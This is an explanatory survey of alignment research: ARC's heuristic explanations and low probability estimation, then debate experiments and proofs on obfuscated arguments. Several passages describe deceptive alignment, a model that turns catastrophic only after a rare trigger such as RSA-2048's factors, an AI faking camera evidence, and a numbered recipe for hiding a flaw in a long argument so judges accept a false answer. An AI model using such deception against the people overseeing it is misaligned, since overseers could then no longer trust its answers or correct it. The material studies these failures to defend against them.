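ARC wanted a weaker kind of argument than a proof, and did not expect anyone to prove that a network's weights make diamonds stay where they are. This weaker argument, called a heuristic explanation, estimates a quantity from the structure of a computation, and a further argument can overturn it. Heuristic explanations often begin with the presumption of independence, which means treating events as unrelated until somebody points out a connection.

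ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a small example. A program reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Measuring the probability that all three conditions occur together by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Measuring the conditions separately takes about three million runs in total. If somebody then showed that the first two conditions always occur together, the estimate would rise from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻¹².

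ARC's approach can work in the worst case only if everything surprising that a network does has an explanation. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle, a term the mathematician Timothy Gowers also uses. The explanations are meant for an algorithm to use, and may be as large and unreadable as the network. ARC's answer to the counterexample about assisted humans is that it hopes to find these explanations by gradient descent, just as the network is trained, so that people don't have to keep up with the network.

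ARC also wanted to use explanations for low probability estimation. *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, imagines developers who can afford 10,000 test runs. If they see no catastrophe, the true rate might be one in 100,000 or one in a trillion, and they can't tell which. Write *M* for the model, *D* for a distribution of inputs, and *C* for a detector that outputs 1 when the model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The quantity to estimate is

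E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D.

With a good estimate of how likely a model is to misbehave, developers could search for input distributions that raise the estimate while training the model to lower it. They could then correct a model that misbehaves only after a rare signal, even if they had never seen it do so.

ARC tried a simple version on small language models. Its method beat naive sampling but not red-teaming, which searches directly for inputs that set off the rare behavior.

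### Objections from former colleagues

Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very skeptical that its larger plan would work. He explained why in three posts, which ARC recommended to its readers.

Matolcsi worried most about what the explanations should take for granted. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appeared together in its training data, and the reasons for that lie in American politics, outside the network. An explanation of the model has to take such facts as given. But if it can also take "the model behaves well when asked to" as a fact about the data, it is useless for alignment. Matolcsi knew of no good way to allow the first kind of assumption and rule out the second.

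The search for explanations also has limited computation, so it has to focus on what matters. Matolcsi imagined a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deep explanations might use up its computation rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity before it reached the part of the model that hides a deception. ARC had itself listed both problems as open.

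Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) asks whether the detector could tell mechanisms apart. Suppose the training episodes contained no nanobots. A robber then sends a swarm of nanobots to carry off the diamond, and the AI builds another swarm that shoots them down, so the diamond falls back into place. Matolcsi doubted that any test could classify this as normal and still flag tampering. He expected false alarms even when a robber brought an unfamiliar drill, while his colleagues expected them only in more outlandish cases.

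As a remedy, ARC had proposed a test based on the fact that half-finished tampering is easy to notice. Removing half the steps from a cover-up may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty vault. With half the steps removed from an honest defense, the diamond may vanish, but the cameras will all show that it is gone. The test fails when a robber attacks the cameras and the AI defends them, because half a defense then also leaves the cameras showing different things, and the test flags an honest AI. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

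Matolcsi also doubted that the detector would catch deceptive alignment. If a model behaves well in training to gain power and later betrays its developers to gain power, it has acted for the same reason both times. This objection is harder to answer than the one about nanobots, because ARC can't resolve it by collecting more varied training episodes.

Low probability estimation has a similar gap. Christiano had once described a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, which is too large for anyone to have factored. Any distribution of test inputs that developers can build will give the correct factors an astronomically small probability, so the estimated chance of catastrophe is also astronomically small, and training to reduce it has no noticeable effect. ARC's usual reply to worries about accuracy was that its estimates need only be as good as the model's own.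 But a scheming model presumably has some idea of how likely the signal it is waiting for is, and Matolcsi pointed out that extracting this belief brings back the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

Dmitry Vaintrob, who spent about three months at ARC, had challenged the foundations of its program. ARC hoped for a single formal language that would cover both logical proof and statistical reasoning, and Vaintrob thought that no such language could exist. He later withdrew this objection after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson helped convince him that a full explanation of a program's surprising behavior might have to combine theorems with claims about what is likely by chance. He still expected the most general version of the idea to fail, because some true statements have no proof and because cryptography can hide the reason for a program's behavior from anyone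 without the key.

### The matching sampling principle

Until 2025 ARC had no standard for deciding when an explanation was good enough. It then adopted one, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that reasoning from a network's structure can estimate its average output at least as well as running it on random inputs. For a network *M* with any given weights θ, there should be an explanation π, not much longer than the list of weights, that allows an estimator *G* to satisfy

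(G(θ, π, ε) − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var[M(x)]

in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. The right-hand side is the squared error one would expect from averaging that many random runs, so the estimator has to do at least as well with the same computation.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word that ARC has not managed to define formally. Roughly, it may never assume that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. In ARC's example, a crude argument suggests that a function of *n* bits should average zero, but the function returns 1 on all hundred inputs tested. Sampling would suggest an average close to 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, counting the hundred tested inputs and leaving the rest at zero, until it received an explanation of why the function keeps returning 1. This caution is counterintuitive but right for a model that may behave well only on the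 inputs people check.

The reason for optimism is that when a circuit's average output is far from the expected one, something must cause the difference. Suppose a circuit with a hundred input bits should output 1 half the time but does so 49% of the time. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If only ten of the bits affect the output, though, an explanation can identify them, and the estimator can then get the exact answer by checking all 1,024 combinations of those bits.

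The conjecture has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes it by requiring one explanation to work for randomly chosen questions about the network. ARC also has a practical version of the conjecture, in which a second algorithm observes the training and builds the explanation alongside the network, taking about as long as the training. Developers would pay about twice as much to train a model, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

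### The plan in 2026

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account of the agenda, describes the process ARC now hopes to build. Software would monitor training, detect structure as it enters the weights, and turn that structure into advice for an estimator. The estimator would use the advice to predict how often the model would do something catastrophic. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimate.

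Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights could be scrambled in this way, no analysis of the finished network would succeed in the worst case. ARC hopes to get around this by monitoring training and recording each piece of structure before anything can obscure it.

ARC has also changed its answer to Matolcsi's main objection. In 2025 its researchers still expected to treat some facts about a computation as inexplicable, such as how much a queen is worth in chess. They now want to explain everything a network has learned and leave unstructured details to the estimator, which handles more of them the longer it runs. So they no longer need to decide which parts of the network to explain. They would use samples only to learn facts about the outside world, because training has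 optimized the model to look good to people, but nobody has optimized the world to fool its observers. One simple fact of this kind is that "Obama" follows "Barack". A method that prefers simple facts wouldn't adopt "the model always behaves well", because that would be about as complicated as the model itself.

This gives ARC a much clearer line than it had before, but it makes the task harder, because its researchers must now explain all of a network's learned structure. They have also spent little time on real data. They would still have to prioritize which facts about the world to model.

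Mechanistic anomaly detection, the idea that replaced the reporter in 2022, has become an optional part of ARC's plan. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on explaining why models perform well at all.

### Results on small networks

ARC's successes so far mostly concern untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) deals with multilayer perceptrons (simple networks made of stacked layers) with random weights. The basic method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the averages, variances and correlations of the numbers in each layer from those in the layer before. It outperforms sampling when the layers are wide but breaks down as the network gets deeper.

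ARC then set up a contest with the platform AIcrowd to find better algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes. ARC allowed any method but strongly expected the best ones to avoid sampling. Some entrants in the first phase instead ran the networks on a fixed set of carefully chosen inputs, and one used 66,048 inputs. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) specified networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons for the second phase, which closed on October 17, 2026.

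Trained networks are much harder to analyze, as ARC's *AlgZoo* showed in January 2026. ARC trained tiny networks on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence, and tried to estimate their accuracy from the weights alone.

| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Result of ARC's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 correct | Far more efficient than sampling |
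| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No adequate estimate |

The researchers learned a good deal about the largest of the three networks. Some of its neurons track the largest number so far, and others track the largest number with one position left out. They used this idea to design by hand a somewhat larger network that is 99% accurate. But most of the neurons in the trained network were too densely connected to analyze, and the researchers could not turn what they knew into an estimate of its accuracy. ARC said that matching random sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough, though the language models it ultimately wants to explain have billions of times as many parameters.

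### What became of the original assumption

In *Returning to ARC*, written when he became executive director in the summer of 2026, Christiano described the plan as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior, which he considers less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

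The second bet resembles an assumption that the ELK report found in amplification and debate, that assisted people can uncover a model's latent knowledge with a practical amount of effort. ARC has replaced the people with an automated search. This is an improvement because the search can take steps that no person would understand and can follow the training as it happens. But the plan still fails if explaining a model takes far more compute than training it, and so far ARC has no method that works even on a network with 432 parameters.

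Human judgment is also needed again at a later stage, because somebody has to say what counts as a catastrophe. In his answers to questions below *Returning to ARC*, Christiano suggested using the estimator to predict how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if he investigated an incident. The estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over, unless the investigation would miss the attempt. This exception is the same problem as a perfect fake in front of the camera. To rule it out, developers would have to refer to the diamond itself rather than to what people would see, and Christiano said that his ideas for doing this are "far from a complete story". Mechanistic anomaly detection was supposed to fill this gap.

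So the counterexamples mostly led ARC to replace one assumption with others. People no longer need to understand everything a model knows, but developers need explanations that are practical to produce, and they still need a way to specify facts that people can't observe. The new version is easier to test, because anyone can compare an estimate of a small network's accuracy with its actual accuracy, while a reporter's honesty is hard to check. Christiano expects that if the bet is wrong, ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

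## Experiments with people: how debate met the obfuscated-arguments problem

When Christiano and colleagues granted in the ELK report that debate works, Christiano already had reason to doubt it. In 2019 and 2020 he had worked with Beth Barnes and others at OpenAI on debates in which people played the AIs. The team changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win, but eventually they found a tactic that no rule change could stop.

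### Physics questions and lay judges

In *Writeup*, their account of the work in the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compared the problem to hiring a physicist. If a layperson pays the physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist can get away with lazy or wrong ones. Rules that can't get reliable answers from human experts in this position will probably also fail with an AI that knows more physics than any human.

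In each debate, two people who understood a physics problem argued over its answer in front of a judge who did not. One defended the correct answer and had to be honest. The other defended a clearly worse answer and could use any trick. Most of the problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need a firm grasp of concepts but little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing. The team avoided questions whose answers experts know only from observation. They gave up on one about slinkies because videos showed what happens but none of the debaters could explain why.

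Workers hired online as judges tended to rush, so the team later screened them with a short test. To qualify, a worker had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

The target was for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. The original plan was to beat two baselines: judges' accuracy before reading anything, and their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which might support either answer. Barnes and colleagues dropped this plan partly because such comparisons are slow. They also found that even smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably reach the right answer. In the theory of debate, the honest side can always steer toward the flaw in a false argument, so it should win almost every time.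 A debate that raised accuracy from 60% to 70% would beat a baseline, but the dishonest side would still win three times in ten, and an AI trained on the results would often be rewarded for lying.

### Tricks and the rules that stopped them

In the earliest debates, the two sides took turns writing short passages, and dishonest debaters could avoid awkward questions. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest side asked whether the other's answer would still hold if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked what "varying" meant, and changed the subject with a new question. Judges could not keep track of which objections the debaters had answered. The team therefore gave debates a recursive structure. Each debater makes an argument of two to four short claims, and the opponent objects to particular claims. The next round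 covers only one of the disputed objections, and this repeats until the disagreement is narrow enough to judge. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

This made it easier to exploit words with more than one meaning, because the judge now saw each claim with little context. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower, its displacement increases, and so water spills over the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but it doesn't follow that any water spills. Water would spill if the ice and the air together displaced more, but they don't. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning suited the claim under attack, and the honest debater had 250 characters to explain the difference to a judge who had never thought about displacement.

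The team responded with cross-examination, which lets the honest debater question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment the opponent made the statement. The copy doesn't know which claim is now under attack, so it can't tailor its answer. If it always gives the same meaning, the honest debater attacks the claim that is false under that meaning. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. An AI is easy to copy, but with people the team either went back to the earlier point and replayed the debate, or brought in a teammate who had seen only the rounds up to that point. In theory, cross-examination also extended debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class of problems in which checking a proposed solution can take exponentially many steps.

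A debater can also mislead with claims that are all true, because breaking a problem down in the wrong way may suggest the wrong answer. The honest debater then has no false statement to object to. So the team added another question to every round: given everything both sides have claimed in that round, which answer is better? The honest debater can choose to argue about that question.

When the rules picked at random which debater would choose the next topic, a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question until the debate ended in a draw. Draws are almost as bad as losses, because a procedure that usually produces them is useless for training. Under the new rule, a debater gives up a small part of their score to choose the topic. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can earn those points back by exposing it, while a dishonest debater attacking a sound argument keeps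 losing points without finding a flaw.

Probabilities needed a rule of their own. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the higher probability to what turns out to be the case, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. The team therefore scored debaters by the logarithm of that probability. Compared with the honest debater, the dishonest one then gains

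ln(0.9999 / 0.98) ≈ 0.02

when the claim is true, and loses

ln(0.02 / 0.0001) ≈ 5.3

when it is false. Over a hundred such claims the exaggeration earns about 2 points and costs about 10.6. A related rule allowed for debaters who know that at least one of two claims is false but not which one. They could say that each has a 50% chance of being true, and that if one is true, the other is false.

### An argument with a flaw nobody can find

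All these rules help an honest debater who knows where the opponent's argument goes wrong. In 2019 Barnes, playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, found a case where the debater doesn't know this. She was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, that one pipe should squirt farther. She was fairly sure this second argument was wrong, but could not find the mistake. A judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler. But people can't reliably weigh two large arguments against each other in a field they don't understand, and debate was meant to make that unnecessary.

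In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated argument problem in *Debate update*. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion, with an error that neither debater can locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but only a few of the steps are wrong, and there are too many steps to search. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

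Barnes and Christiano gave a recipe for building such arguments:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Pick a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that it sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it would really help your case if you could assume it.
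4. Argue that the claim is true and that your answer follows from it.
5. Defend each of these two statements in the same way, and repeat.

After many rounds, either the claim under discussion happens to be true, or the dishonest debater has collected enough false assumptions to prove a false answer easily.

Formal logic provides an exact version. Write X ⇒ Y for "if X, then Y", which is false only when X is true and Y is false. Suppose that the dishonest debater wants to prove F, which both sides know to be false. The debater picks an unrelated statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both A and A ⇒ F. Together they imply F, so one of them must be false, but nobody can say which without knowing whether A is true. The debater then picks two more such statements, B and C, and defends A with the claims B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. The defense of A ⇒ F has the same form, using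 C. That makes four claims, and exactly one is false:

| What is the case | The only false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A is false, B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A is true, C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A is true, C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

Each row has a probability of one in four. Adding another level gives eight claims, and ten levels in total give 1,024, of which one is false. A debate follows a single path down to one claim. An honest debater who has to guess at every fork reaches the false claim with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Otherwise the judge sees a true claim, and the dishonest debater appears to be right.

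Judges can't protect themselves by distrusting long arguments, because honest arguments can be long too. Take an honest argument with 1,024 steps, all of which have to hold, and suppose that the judge is 99.9% sure of each one. If errors are independent, the probability that the whole argument is right is

0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.36.

The dishonest debater can reasonably object that there is probably a mistake somewhere. To be 90% sure of the conclusion of an argument with 1,024 steps, the judge would have to be about 99.99% sure of every step. Checking steps at random doesn't help much, since the judge would have to check 922 of them to have a 90% chance of finding a single flaw.

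The judge therefore sees much the same thing in both cases. There is a long argument, and nearly every step anyone checks is sound. One debater trusts the whole argument, and the other insists it contains an error but can't point to it.

The honest arguments in the physics debates had this weakness. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two of them, and one had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. When a dispute reached a single claim, the debaters' confidence in it often differed only slightly, for instance 100% against 96%. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim about physics to side with the honest debater, which was probably too much to expect.

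### RSA-2048 as an illustration

In another of their examples, the debaters argue over whether RSA-2048, a number nobody has factored, has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a primality test, a quick calculation that can show a number has such factors without finding them, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X, claims that there is no factor below X and no factor above X, and concludes that there are none at all. At least one of these claims is false, but the dishonest debater has chosen X so that either seems equally likely to be the false one. An honest debater who always knew which to attack could factor RSA-2048. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest side's proof must contain an error, though nobody can say where.

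Barnes and Christiano did not think this case would cause trouble in a real debate. The honest debater could explain to the judge that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. If a capable opponent finds no mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one, whereas failing to find a factor is only weak evidence that none exists. Judges could learn to reject the dishonest kind of argument. The physics arguments were more worrying because they had no such telltale feature.

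One reader suggested that the honest debater should start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons might be hard to defend. For example, a physicist who has solved many problems may feel that one way of breaking a problem down is messier than another. The physicist may be right to trust that feeling, but can't prove to a layperson that it is reliable.

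### From PSPACE to MA

Irving and his coauthors had stated openly that their PSPACE proof needs debaters with unlimited computing power, which nobody expected real AIs to have. Barnes and Christiano explained that they had instead hoped a capable model might have learned clever ways of representing a problem. These would let it find its way around an argument far too large to write out and pick out the few parts that a judge needed to see. The hidden assumption was that the model would have such representations, but a model can know that a conclusion is false without having any representation that shows where a particular argument for it fails.

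If the honest debater can only guess which branch to follow, the second debater adds no more than a coin flip would. A single debater might as well write out the whole argument and let the judge inspect a few steps at random, as the wedding host inspects a few tables. This arrangement corresponds to the complexity class MA, and it requires an argument short enough for the debater to write out. Barnes and Christiano had once hoped for PSPACE and even NEXP, but they concluded that judges can trust only conclusions in MA when debaters are limited to polynomial time.

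In practice, this leaves two kinds of argument that a judge can rely on. One is small enough that a search would find even a single flaw. The other is robust enough to survive a few flaws, so if its conclusion is wrong, a random check will probably show it. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions rest on neither kind. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident of a claim even when they could not, in any reasonable time, break it down into steps that a layperson can check. Their confidence comes from concepts they have learned and from experience of when those concepts work.

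Barnes later told Filan that the proofs about MA had been "a bit of a headache" and that she wasn't sure they were all correct. The result is fairly clear when every step of an argument has to hold and the debaters have no idea where the flaw is. It is less clear when some steps are alternatives, because one can fail while the conclusion still holds.

Irving and others had pointed out years before that the best play in a debate might require an intractable computation. The only new observation Barnes and Christiano claimed was that dishonest people arguing in ordinary language can often create such situations and make them look like honest play. The human debates suggested that a dishonest debater might be able to cause this problem on almost any question, not just in special cases such as factoring.

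### Why amplification has the same problem

In amplification, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a way of splitting a question into subquestions the model can't answer. Suppose the person wants to know whether RSA-2048 has any factors and divides the possible factors into a million ranges. The model can't factor the number, so for each range it gives the most likely answer, that there is no factor there. Almost all of these answers are right, but the person combines them and wrongly concludes that the number has no factors.

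Good and bad ways of splitting a question can both produce many plausible answers. According to Barnes and Christiano, people can't always tell a good split from a bad one without going through every subquestion, which is the work amplification is meant to avoid.

This mattered more to them than debate did. Barnes told Filan that she and Christiano mostly didn't expect anyone to train AI systems by debate and thought developers would use something closer to amplification. They studied debate because it has basically the same limitations as amplification and is much easier to test with people. Simulating a tree of thirty subquestions takes thirty people, none of whom is allowed to see the whole problem, while a debate needs only two debaters and a judge.

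### How good the evidence is

Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They published three, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. A reader asked whether they had tested whether other experts could find the flaws, and they replied that they had not done so systematically. The claim that an equally skilled opponent can't find the error therefore rests mainly on the judgment of the people who designed the arguments.

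Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team had come up with a number of such arguments, "eyeballed them", and moved on once it was convinced. She didn't think outsiders should necessarily believe the result. She also noticed that her sense of what was suspicious depended on the subject. In mechanics, an argument that avoided using conservation of energy might seem suspicious to her, but in quantum physics she wouldn't know what a normal argument looks like.

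*Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, announced a debate protocol that, under certain assumptions, prevents dishonest debaters from benefiting from obfuscation. In the discussion below the post, Barnes raised further doubts about her own work. She wrote that her recipe might not work for arbitrary claims, and that the honest debaters in her experiments might have used poor tactics. With several independent lines of evidence, she suggested, they could perhaps have made arguments that would hold even if one line contained a mistake.

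The experiments showed that the problem can arise in ordinary language, on questions that nobody chose for being computationally hard. They didn't establish how often it arises or how well a practiced opponent could cope with it.

### Later studies with human judges

Later researchers mostly went back to comparing debate with a baseline, and switched from physics problems to reading comprehension. In *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022), participants answered difficult questions about stories of about 5,000 words that they didn't have enough time to read. Skilled writers had prepared arguments for and against each possible answer, with pointers to key passages. Participants did no better with the arguments than without them, and adding counterarguments in a follow-up didn't help either. Christiano suspected that longer debates could handle these questions, and thought that their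 failure would be significant evidence against debate.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested longer debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, with debaters mostly from New York University's debate team. The judges saw the science fiction story under debate only in short quotations that the debaters chose and the software verified. They were right in 84% of debates, compared with 74% in a setup called consultancy, where they questioned a single expert who argued for the right or the wrong answer at random. Because some of the questions were faulty, the researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would score only about 92.5%. The better half of the judges reached at least 90%.

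This is the best result so far for debate between people, and it comes close to the bar OpenAI's team had set. But it is weak evidence about obfuscated arguments. The average debate lasted 2.7 rounds, too few for anyone to build a large tree of claims. Both debaters could read the whole story, so an honest debater could usually find the passage that contradicted a lie. Judges got about two dozen debates wrong. The most common causes were that the honest debater had failed to use important evidence (46%) and that the judge had stopped after one round (25%). Only 4% of these debates were hard to follow even for an attentive judge. Michael and colleagues warned that there might be strong dishonest strategies their debaters had not discovered.

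Other studies tested whether debates between AIs can change human judges' minds. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate raised accuracy on the COVID-19 claims by up to 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream beliefs, but by only 4.7 points among skeptics. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues chose unfamiliar scientific topics and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, while consultancy brought no improvement. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

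These gains are real, but 57.6% accuracy on a choice between two answers is only a little better than chance. Each debater also had only three turns of up to 100 words. Debates this short can show whether a judge learns something from hearing both sides, but not whether honest debaters keep their advantage when an argument has a thousand steps.

Barnes made a similar complaint in the 2025 discussion. To show that a method beats a baseline with statistical significance, researchers need many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. She would rather see well-trained, well-informed judges spend a long time on each debate, with success defined as getting the right answer "with very high reliability". Irving agreed, and thought this high standard set her experiments apart from some of the later ones. He considered the follow-up experiments too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments,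 and hoped to see more studies with people and datasets designed to probe the problem.

Baselines are still useful because a high score can have causes other than the method. If an AI system is right 95% of the time, people who simply believe it will pass a 90% threshold without overseeing anything. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested two simple ways of helping people check an AI's answers and found no overall advantage for either. In their main experiment, participants became more confident in the system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. OpenAI's team avoided the problem of judges simply believing the AI by assigning one debater to each answer, since believing both debaters doesn't tell a judge which answer is right.

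Barnes had already described to Filan the experiment she wanted on obfuscated arguments. Researchers would ask experts to construct such arguments, then test whether other people could tell them from honest ones. If people couldn't, that would show the problem is real. But she thought that even if they could, the result might not be convincing, because people don't normally argue this way and may be bad at constructing such arguments, while an AI trained on debates could get very good at it.

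## Proofs: what debate needs in order to withstand obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano saw two ways to deal with obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can locate the error. One was to trust what models have learned from data instead of checking it through debate. The other was to identify a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws. Theorists have mostly worked on the second, and their theorems state the conditions such arguments must meet.

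### Completeness and soundness

A debate protocol is complete if an honest debater with a true answer can win whatever the opponent does. It is sound if a dishonest debater with a false answer can't beat a competent opponent. Human judgments vary, so formal definitions use probabilities. A protocol might guarantee, for instance, that a true claim wins at least three fifths of the time and a false one at most two fifths. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap between those probabilities.

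Obfuscation can threaten either soundness or completeness, depending on how the judge treats a long argument that nobody has refuted. If the judge accepts it, liars can win, so soundness fails. If the judge rejects every argument that might hide a flaw, soundness holds, but the judge also rejects long honest arguments, so completeness fails. This is why Barnes always thought of obfuscation as a completeness problem.

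### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 theorem about debate gave both debaters unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) limited the work of the honest debater as well as the judge. They modeled human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions. The debaters predict the oracle's answers, and only the judge consults actual people, which is expensive.

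Suppose checking a legal contract takes *T* steps, each of which a person could judge. Alice writes out every step with its result. Bob looks for a mistake and points to it. The human judge checks only that step, so even if the contract has 10,000 passages, the judge reads only the disputed one. An honest debater needs roughly *T* log *T* steps of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and people answer the same number of questions however large *T* is.

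A second theorem allows for people who disagree. In its example, the debaters, Alice and Bob, review research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in one study. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long argument, so this theorem also requires that if every human probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most *K*δ, for some number *K*. The number of human judgments then grows with *K*² instead of the length of the argument. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge would need about 20 million judgments of the disputed step even for *K* = 1. The theorem therefore describes how the number of judgments grows, but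 not how many a usable version would need.

### Arguments too long to write out

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out a complete argument that people could check, given enough time. An AI may not be able to do this for everything it knows. It may have learned a shortcut from vast amounts of text, while an argument that people could check would be as long as the text itself.

Recursion would get around this. Suppose Alice's reasoning takes 1,000 steps that only an AI can judge, and each expands into 1,000 steps that people can judge. Writing out everything would take a million steps, but expanding only the step that Bob disputes would bring the total to 2,000.

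But recursion makes debate vulnerable to obfuscated arguments again. If Alice hides one wrong answer in her short version, among questions that neither debater can answer, Bob has to expand all 1,000 steps to be sure of finding it, which eliminates the saving.

One possible repair lets Bob test whether Alice can answer such questions. If she claims to know that a large number has no factors in some range, Bob multiplies two primes of his own choosing and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the product. He knows the factors, so he can check the copy's answer. This works only if the copy can't tell the test from a real question. Bob also can't efficiently create questions whose answers he knows for some problems, including ones built on cryptographic hash functions.

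### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer ask Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, makes the argument, and Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each part of it is to be true:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim at issue is true. Alice's opening reward is larger the more probable Bob considers her answer.
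2. Alice states whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The judge works out what these imply for the original claim. If the result differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference, multiplied by the stake for that round. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
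5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the procedure repeats from step 2.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice gains or loses the difference between the verdict and Bob's probability.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise by a fixed factor ρ each round, so that catching Bob late makes up for anything Alice lost earlier.

With ρ = 2 and a single split, the stakes are 1/4, 1/2 and 1. Alice claims that at least two of three drug trials are sound, and all three are. If Bob is honest, he gives 100% throughout, and Alice earns 0.25. If he instead gives her claim 20%, Alice objects that this is too low. If he then tells the truth about the trials, his new figures imply 100%, and she gains half of the 0.8 difference. To stay consistent with 20%, he has to put at least one trial at 47% or lower. Alice picks that trial, and a person finds it sound.

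Now suppose that Alice makes a false claim and rests it on three subclaims that must all be true. One is false, and neither debater knows which. If Bob had to find it, he would guess wrong two times out of three. Here he gives the main claim 0% and each subclaim 2/3, adding that exactly one is false. These figures agree, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. She then picks a subclaim and objects that 2/3 is too low. Her average gain is

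2/3 × 1/3 − 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.

| Situation | Opening | Consistency | Human verdict | Alice's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bob lies about the claim, then tells the truth | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Bob lies throughout | 0.05 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Alice lies, and neither knows where the flaw is | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice lies, and only she knows where the flaw is | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

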